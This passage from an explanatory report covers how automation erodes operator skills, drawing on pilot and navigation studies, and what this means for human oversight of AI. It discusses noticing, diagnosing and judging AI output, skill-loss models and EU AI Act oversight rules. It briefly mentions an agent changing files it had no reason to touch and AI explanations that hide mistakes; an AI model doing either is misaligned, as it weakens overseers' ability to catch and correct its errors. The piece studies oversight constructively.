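Pilots could also practise by checking the automation's work, for example by roughly calculating for themselves when to start descending. Casner and colleagues recommend this, but question whether people can get better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. So far, the main support for their recommendation is the link they found between mind wandering and navigation errors.

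### Taking over for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly handing a task back to people would reduce attention lapses. They used the same kind of flight simulation as the earlier experiments on missed faults, with an automatic system monitoring the engine gauges.

The experiment lasted for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges from the automatic system for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been catching too few faults took over. The remaining participants used the automatic system throughout.

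Everyone did poorly for the first 40 minutes. Once the automatic system was back on, both groups that had used manual control caught significantly more of the faults it missed than the people who had never taken over.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of conference papers, includes figures from an experiment with the same design. Its 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35 per cent of the faults the automation missed in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had the ten minutes of manual control averaged about 62 per cent afterwards.

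The same collection describes tests of experienced pilots. In one, eight pilots caught about 70 per cent of the faults when they watched the gauges without help, but only about 55 per cent when backing up the automatic system. In another, pilots also caught more faults after a period of manual control.

The benefit wore off over the following blocks. In another experiment, people took over the gauges twice, half an hour apart, and their performance stayed better overall than before the first takeover. Occasional manual control might therefore keep people alert through a long shift, though these experiments lasted at most about two hours.

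This is good evidence of a remedy for attention lapses, because ten minutes is too short to restore a faded skill and people could already find the faults. It may work because doing the task gets people involved in it again, or only because the interruption reminds them that the gauges matter. To find out which, researchers would need another group that got a reminder but no manual control.

Researchers have much less evidence that taking over from automation keeps skills from fading over months or years. In *Dynamic Decision Aiding*, Hilburn calls the early evidence on monitoring and manual skills preliminary and notes that most of it comes from simple control and monitoring tasks. Watching a gauge for a fault is far easier than working out why an aircraft is behaving strangely.

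Switching too often may also hurt performance. In one of the experiments in Morrison's collection, people could hand the steering to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes. Those who switched more often tended to perform worse, although the analysis was preliminary and people who were struggling may have asked for help more often. Performance seemed to suffer less when people decided for themselves when to switch.

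### Navigation aids that teach the route

People can sometimes practice a skill while using the tool. The tutoring chatbot that Bastani and colleagues tested avoided the harm of the plain chatbot by giving hints. A navigation aid could likewise give directions that help people remember where they have been.

*Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems Lead to Incidental Spatial Learning* (Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss, 2017) compared three kinds of navigation directions, using 46 people in a driving simulator. One group heard ordinary directions, such as "Please turn right at the next intersection". Another heard directions that named a landmark and its use: "Please turn right at the concert hall. Here you can attend concerts." The third heard directions that linked landmarks to personal details, such as the driver's favourite film at the cinema.

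The drive had seven turns and took about eight minutes. Afterwards everyone had to drive the same route without directions and sketch a map of it. The table gives the average results.

| Test | Ordinary directions | Landmarks | Landmarks with personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when repeating the route | 4.94 | 2.25 | 1.54 |
| Landmarks placed correctly on the map | 3.71 | 5.88 | 6.31 |
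| Landmarks shown with the correct turn | 1.88 | 4.25 | 5.23 |

Naming landmarks cut the errors by more than half, with an effect size of about 1.2. Adding personal details made no significant further difference, so a navigation company could probably leave them out. All the drivers followed the same route. Those who heard about landmarks kept to their lane and speed as well as the others and didn't find the drive significantly more demanding.

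The large effect on errors is convincing, but the test was narrow. Everyone finished within an hour, so the experiment can't show how long the knowledge lasts. The maps were too poor to show whether drivers had learned the overall layout, and the one person who scored them knew which directions each driver had heard.

Leaving some decisions to the traveller has worked less well. *Free Choice Navigation in the Real World* (Mazurkiewicz, Kattenbeck and Giannopoulos, 2023) tested a system that starts by telling walkers only the direction and distance to their destination. After that, it gives an instruction only when it predicts they are likely to go too far out of their way, or when they have almost arrived. Twenty-six people used it on the outskirts of Vienna, while 22 followed ordinary turn-by-turn directions.

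The people with more freedom did not do significantly better on any of the tests. Their average error in pointing back to the start was 25 degrees, compared with 18 for the turn-by-turn group, and they marked an average of 5.9 landmarks on a map, compared with 7.6. They estimated the distance they had walked more accurately. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect anything but large effects. The turn-by-turn group could also see a map, which may have made up for having fewer decisions to make.

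All 22 people with turn-by-turn directions arrived, but only 23 of the 26 with free choice did. Those 23 walked 19 per cent further than the shortest route, which adds between one and two minutes on routes of 550 to 750 metres. People may accept this, since 81 respondents to a survey for the study said they would walk 61 per cent further on average to learn more about their surroundings. They might not do so in practice, for example when walking to work in the rain.

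Other designs have had mixed results. Mazurkiewicz and colleagues describe a phone map by Huang and colleagues that highlights the area within which any route stays below a chosen length. Its users drew better maps than people with Google Maps but were no better at pointing back to the start. In an experiment by Clemenson and colleagues, people who followed a sound coming from the direction of their destination later pointed to places more accurately than people who had followed instructions.

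Removing the instructions alone doesn't seem to be enough. Savino and colleagues compared a phone map that only displayed the route with one that gave full directions. People drew 87 per cent of the turns correctly with the route-only map and 86 per cent with full directions, though scores that high left little room for either group to do better.

Naming landmarks is therefore the best-supported change, and it takes the traveller almost no effort. Studies have shown that it helps people learn a route, but not that it preserves their general ability to navigate. To test whether it does, researchers would have to give people different navigation apps for a year or more and then see how well they found their way in a new place without one.

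### What practice costs

In the invented training schedule, practising both skills every four months takes each pilot four more hours a year than the middle option. For an airline with 3,000 pilots, that is 12,000 hours a year that pilots could spend flying or practising something else.

Practice on real flights also leads to errors. At the error rates in Casner and colleagues' simulator tests, flying one arrival in ten by hand without a flight director would raise the share of courses, speeds and altitudes that pilots miss from 3.5 per cent to about 4 per cent. Most of the extra errors would probably be harmless, because crews can choose quiet moments and a second pilot is watching. But practising in quiet moments prepares pilots poorly for an emergency, so they still need a simulator for the hardest situations.

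Handing a task back to someone who is already busy has a similar drawback. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, automating one of three tasks improved people's performance on the other two by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. They would presumably lose that improvement whenever they took the task back.

Some skills are not worth the time and effort needed to maintain them. A tourist in a city for one afternoon, for example, has little reason to learn its streets. Whether airline pilots should keep practising with radio beacons depends on how often the flight computer fails and whether air traffic controllers can guide the aircraft when it does. Those hours might be better spent practising how to work out which instrument is wrong, a skill pilots need in any aircraft.

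Letting a skill fade and relearning it later can also take less effort than keeping it up, since people usually relearn faster than they first learned. The FAA recommends simulator training for pilots who must requalify after a long absence. Relearning later works only when people know in advance that they will need the skill.

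## What carries over to people who oversee capable AI

People who oversee an AI system rarely know in advance when it will fail, so they can't let a skill fade and plan to relearn it in time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument about this problem, mainly in the context of industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then loses the practice needed to take over, but also needs more skill than on an ordinary day because something has usually gone wrong by then.

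The evidence supports some premises better than others. One premise is that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. This premise fits airline pilots well, since long-haul crews can still fly by hand but less precisely.

Bainbridge also argued that people recall their knowledge of a process easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire it only by using it and seeing what happens. The 747 pilots' trouble with charts is consistent with the first claim. The second has firmer support, because programmers randomly given an AI assistant learned less about the code library they were using. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack the same skills because they had never learned them, rather than because they had lost them.

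Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, and Bainbridge noted that finding this out takes time. Those running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing. The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit less than three minutes before the aircraft hit the sea.

The premise about attention is harder to judge. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments didn't test conditions that uneventful, because their gauges went wrong more than once a minute.

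Bainbridge's remaining premise applies even to operators who stay in practice. A company installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to assess them either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", but that depends on whether checking a decision is easier than making it.

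### Notice, diagnose, judge and intervene

An overseer has four things to do, and the older tools offer some evidence about each.

| Task | Example with an AI agent | Evidence from older tools |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | See that the agent changed a file it had no reason to touch | Nearly all the 747 pilots noticed false readings, but most students accepted a calculator's answer of 60 for 1994 − 1942 |
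| Diagnose the problem | Work out whether the instructions, the data or the AI is at fault | Only 9 of 16 pilots worked out what had failed when their heading was false |
| Judge the output | Decide whether the result is good enough to use | Good estimators trusted a rigged calculator over their own estimates |
| Intervene | Stop the agent, undo its changes or finish the work by hand | Pilots flying by hand met about 90 per cent of their assignments |

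The skills most at risk seem to be diagnosing problems and keeping track of the situation, which diagnosis depends on. Cognitive skills like these tend to fade faster than physical control, and people get little practice at them while the machine works.

Skill at routine execution seems the least likely to fade, and an overseer who only has to press a stop button needs hardly any skill. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records could leave them split between two systems, and someone would then have to understand what the agent was doing to finish the move.

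Noticing problems depends heavily on attention, and someone can look busy without being attentive. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that people can keep prompting an agent and approving its actions while attending only superficially to the details. Bainbridge described the same problem in control rooms. Managers made operators keep a written log so that they would watch the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

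### Where the comparison with older tools fails

A calculator takes over arithmetic and a GPS device takes over navigation, but an AI assistant can write a program, its tests and an explanation of how it works. Someone who accepts all three gets no practice at writing or checking code.

AI also lets people do work they never learned to do. All the pilots in the simulator studies had a licence, so the studies can't show how well an untrained person would supervise an autopilot. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that AI agents let employees work outside their field, and that automating junior jobs could leave people without a way to become experts. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming competitions, participants could not reliably judge AI output in areas they didn't fully understand.

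AI failures are also less predictable. An autopilot that disconnects sounds a warning, while a chatbot's wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously", because a machine that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In a hypothetical case, an engineer can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour for four hours a day, or 1,200 lines. If an agent writes 12,000 lines a day, 90 per cent of them go unread, however skilled the engineer is.

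A pilot may have only seconds to react, but someone checking a contract or a piece of software that an AI has written can often wait until the next day, look things up or ask a colleague. They therefore don't need to be able to use their skills as quickly as a pilot does.

### Checking work that the checker could not do

People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a long search by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 works. If all work were like this, overseers could lose the ability to do a task and still check the result.

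*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from tests of AI models. Three models checked their own solutions to difficult maths problems step by step. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. Even a model that approved every step would match the share it had got right, because it would judge exactly those steps correctly. The three models did better than that, but this doesn't establish that checking is easy, for them or for people.

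Studies of programming come closest to answering the question for people, although they don't compare reviewers who could have written the code with reviewers who couldn't. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' accounts of how they check AI-written code. In 53 per cent of them, the scientist ran the code to see whether it worked without errors. Only 19 per cent mentioned reading it, and 3 per cent mentioned a set of tests. Almost anyone can run a program, but one that runs without errors may still calculate the wrong thing.

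Confidence is a poor guide to whether such checks succeed. Most of the scientists in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) were confident that they could verify the code, but records of their work showed that several times they had failed to. Some relied on the AI's explanation of its code, which may repeat the code's mistakes. The researchers weren't looking for failed checks, so the study can't show how common such failures are.

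In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 developers build an application with their own AI tools. In the survey, 99 per cent had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93 per cent said that AI had solved a problem in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. These figures don't show how often either happens, and developers also approve bugs written by their colleagues.

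The more useful finding is that developers understood code better if they had written it or if it followed their team's conventions. Seniority made little difference. A team might therefore keep AI-written code checkable by having the AI follow those conventions. Developers who said they read code carefully also said they accepted fewer bugs, though this is only a correlation.

Being able to do a task does seem to help people check it, but the experienced radiologists' mistakes show that it is no guarantee.

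Mechanical checks can replace some of the skill. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Neither fatigue nor the author's confidence affects the check. People can then rely on the theorem, as written, without being able to follow the proof.

Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people wanted. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts lists, with proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Anyone who understands sorting can see this gap once it is pointed out, but a similar gap in the rules for a hospital's scheduling system could be very hard to spot.

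*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the most important factor is whether the specification is complete enough to check the result against, rather than how difficult the task is. AI does well, and its mistakes show up, when developers have a test to run or a crash to reproduce. Bad work can look fine and take a lot of work to check when they have nothing like that, as with the accuracy of documentation or the quality of the tests themselves.

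Margondai and colleagues distinguish skill at verifying output from the judgement to know what to want and what counts as success. Proof checkers can take over much of the verification but not the judgement.

If an AI system becomes better than any human at a task, keeping human skills at their present level may not be enough to check its work. A chess grandmaster who practises every day often can't tell whether a strong computer's strange move is a blunder or part of a plan too deep for a person to see. The grandmaster can eventually find out from how the game ends, but people overseeing an AI's long-term investment plan or new drug might have to wait years to learn whether it worked.

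### When fewer errors do more harm

Better AI may leave overseers with less practice and less reason to pay attention, but it also makes fewer errors. In an invented example, the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent while the overseer becomes half as good at catching errors.

| | Earlier AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 tasks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share the overseer catches | 80% | 40% |
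| Errors missed | 200 (2%) | 60 (0.6%) |

The better AI clearly leads to fewer missed errors. Even if the overseer caught nothing, 100 errors would be missed, half of the 200 missed with the weaker AI.

The advantage disappears if people use the better AI for much more work. With four times as many tasks, the overseer would miss 240 errors instead of 200, although the company would also get far more done.

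Rare but severe errors can also make the better AI more harmful overall. Suppose that both versions make two disastrous errors in every 10,000 tasks, each as harmful as 1,000 ordinary ones. The overseer misses an average of 0.4 disastrous errors with the earlier AI, and the total harm equals about 600 ordinary errors. With the better AI, the overseer misses an average of 1.2, and the total harm rises to about 1,260. The better AI does more harm whenever a disastrous error is more than about 176 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

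This happens only because the improvement did not make disastrous errors rarer. If they had also become ten times rarer, total harm would have fallen by 70 per cent. Disastrous errors have to fall to less than a third of their earlier number to make up for the overseer's lower catch rate, and an average error rate doesn't show whether they have.

The catch rate, too, could have fallen without any loss of skill. Suppose an overseer catches 90 per cent of obvious errors and 40 per cent of subtle ones, and the earlier AI made 800 obvious errors and 200 subtle ones. The overseer caught 720 of the obvious errors and 80 of the subtle ones, or 80 per cent of the total. If the better AI makes 100 errors, all of them subtle, the catch rate falls to 40 per cent although the overseer is as good as ever. To detect a decline in skill, an employer would have to plant errors of the same difficulty every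 year.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how a better automatic checker could weaken the skills of the staff who back it up. In their model, staff and the checker look for the same errors. As the checker improves, a skilled person catches fewer extra errors while it is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice.

They measure how well errors can be told apart from good work by d′, the same scale as in the test of recognising buildings. The square of d′ is the sum of three parts:

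d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

With the weaker checker, the sum is 0.25 + 5.12 + 2.25 = 7.62, so d′ is 2.76. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of good work, they catch about 87 per cent of errors. When the checker fails, its 2.25 drops out of the sum. The table compares the results for two organisations that each choose the policy with the lowest total cost, including practice and the harm from errors.

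| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Human skill the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| Errors missed on average over the long run | 15.0% | 8.8% |

The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the stronger checker still reduces missed errors on average. This becomes a problem if the most harmful errors occur just when the checker fails.

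Training that starts after a failure begins would come too late to prevent the first errors. If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need to start with about 1.37 times the minimum skill to stay above the minimum until then.

These results come from a simulation, and nobody knows how fast reviewers actually lose skill. Gan and Gan also note that some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable. If a checker has this effect, improving it might not weaken the reason to keep experts.

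### How much the worry is justified

People who think deskilling threatens oversight can argue that the damage will stay hidden while the AI performs well. Overseers will keep approving work, so the safeguard will look intact. But each improvement in the AI will leave them with less practice, and the errors that remain will be the hardest to spot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that some users may never develop the basic skills they would need to become experts. Today's experts mostly learned their work before AI could do it. If too few younger people replace them, an organisation can't fix the problem with a refresher course, because training new experts takes years and requires existing experts to teach them.

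One argument against making everyone practise is that researchers have measured little skill decay in experienced people, such as airline pilots flying by hand or the Norwegian doctors after they lost their AI. People with intact skills were also poor at catching a machine's errors, so an employer may gain more from mechanical checks or a second AI than from practice. Where AI is better than any human, practice may not help at all.

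Losing a technical skill can also free people to concentrate on something more valuable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that focusing on judgement and character could turn the loss of technical skills into "re-skilling". But it presents this as something people would have to work at, and it offers no sure way to keep a particular skill from fading when people always delegate it.

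Trained adults seem to lose skills slowly or only in part when they rely on tools. There is stronger evidence for concern about beginners, because randomised trials show that pupils and programmers can learn less when AI does the work for them. An employer with a limited training budget should therefore probably worry more about how new staff will learn to check AI than about whether experienced staff are losing their skills. The exception is work where a single missed error could be catastrophic, because even a partial loss of skill matters there.

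### Rules that require understanding

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Its *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, decide to override it, and stop it. These abilities are close to noticing, diagnosing, judging and intervening. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

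The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards for complying with the law weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. The amendment also softened a separate duty on companies, which now have to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure it.

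Gan and Gan point out that the law doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the law pays too little attention to the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Margondai and colleagues cite Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies can give a false sense of security.

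Nuclear power has more specific rules. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an annual test and practise handling abnormal events. A similar rule for people who oversee AI could require a minimum amount of unaided checking and a regular test with planted errors. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can identify a team that falls far short of a demanding target, but can't detect a small decline from one period to the next, so the test would need to be large.

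Researchers have begun to set their own rules. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, asks authors to show that they understand the papers they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For its 2027 meeting, the conference limits each author to five papers and requires a video explaining each one. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

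According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, each paper's video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show a human author presenting the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and lists 1,665. At 20 minutes each, the videos would take more than 550 hours to watch.

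The video tests whether an author can explain a proof, which reviewers can't tell from the proof being correct. But authors may use AI to prepare the talk, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recording. A live discussion would be harder to rehearse. Asking authors to find an error planted in a copy of their own proof would test whether they could have checked it.
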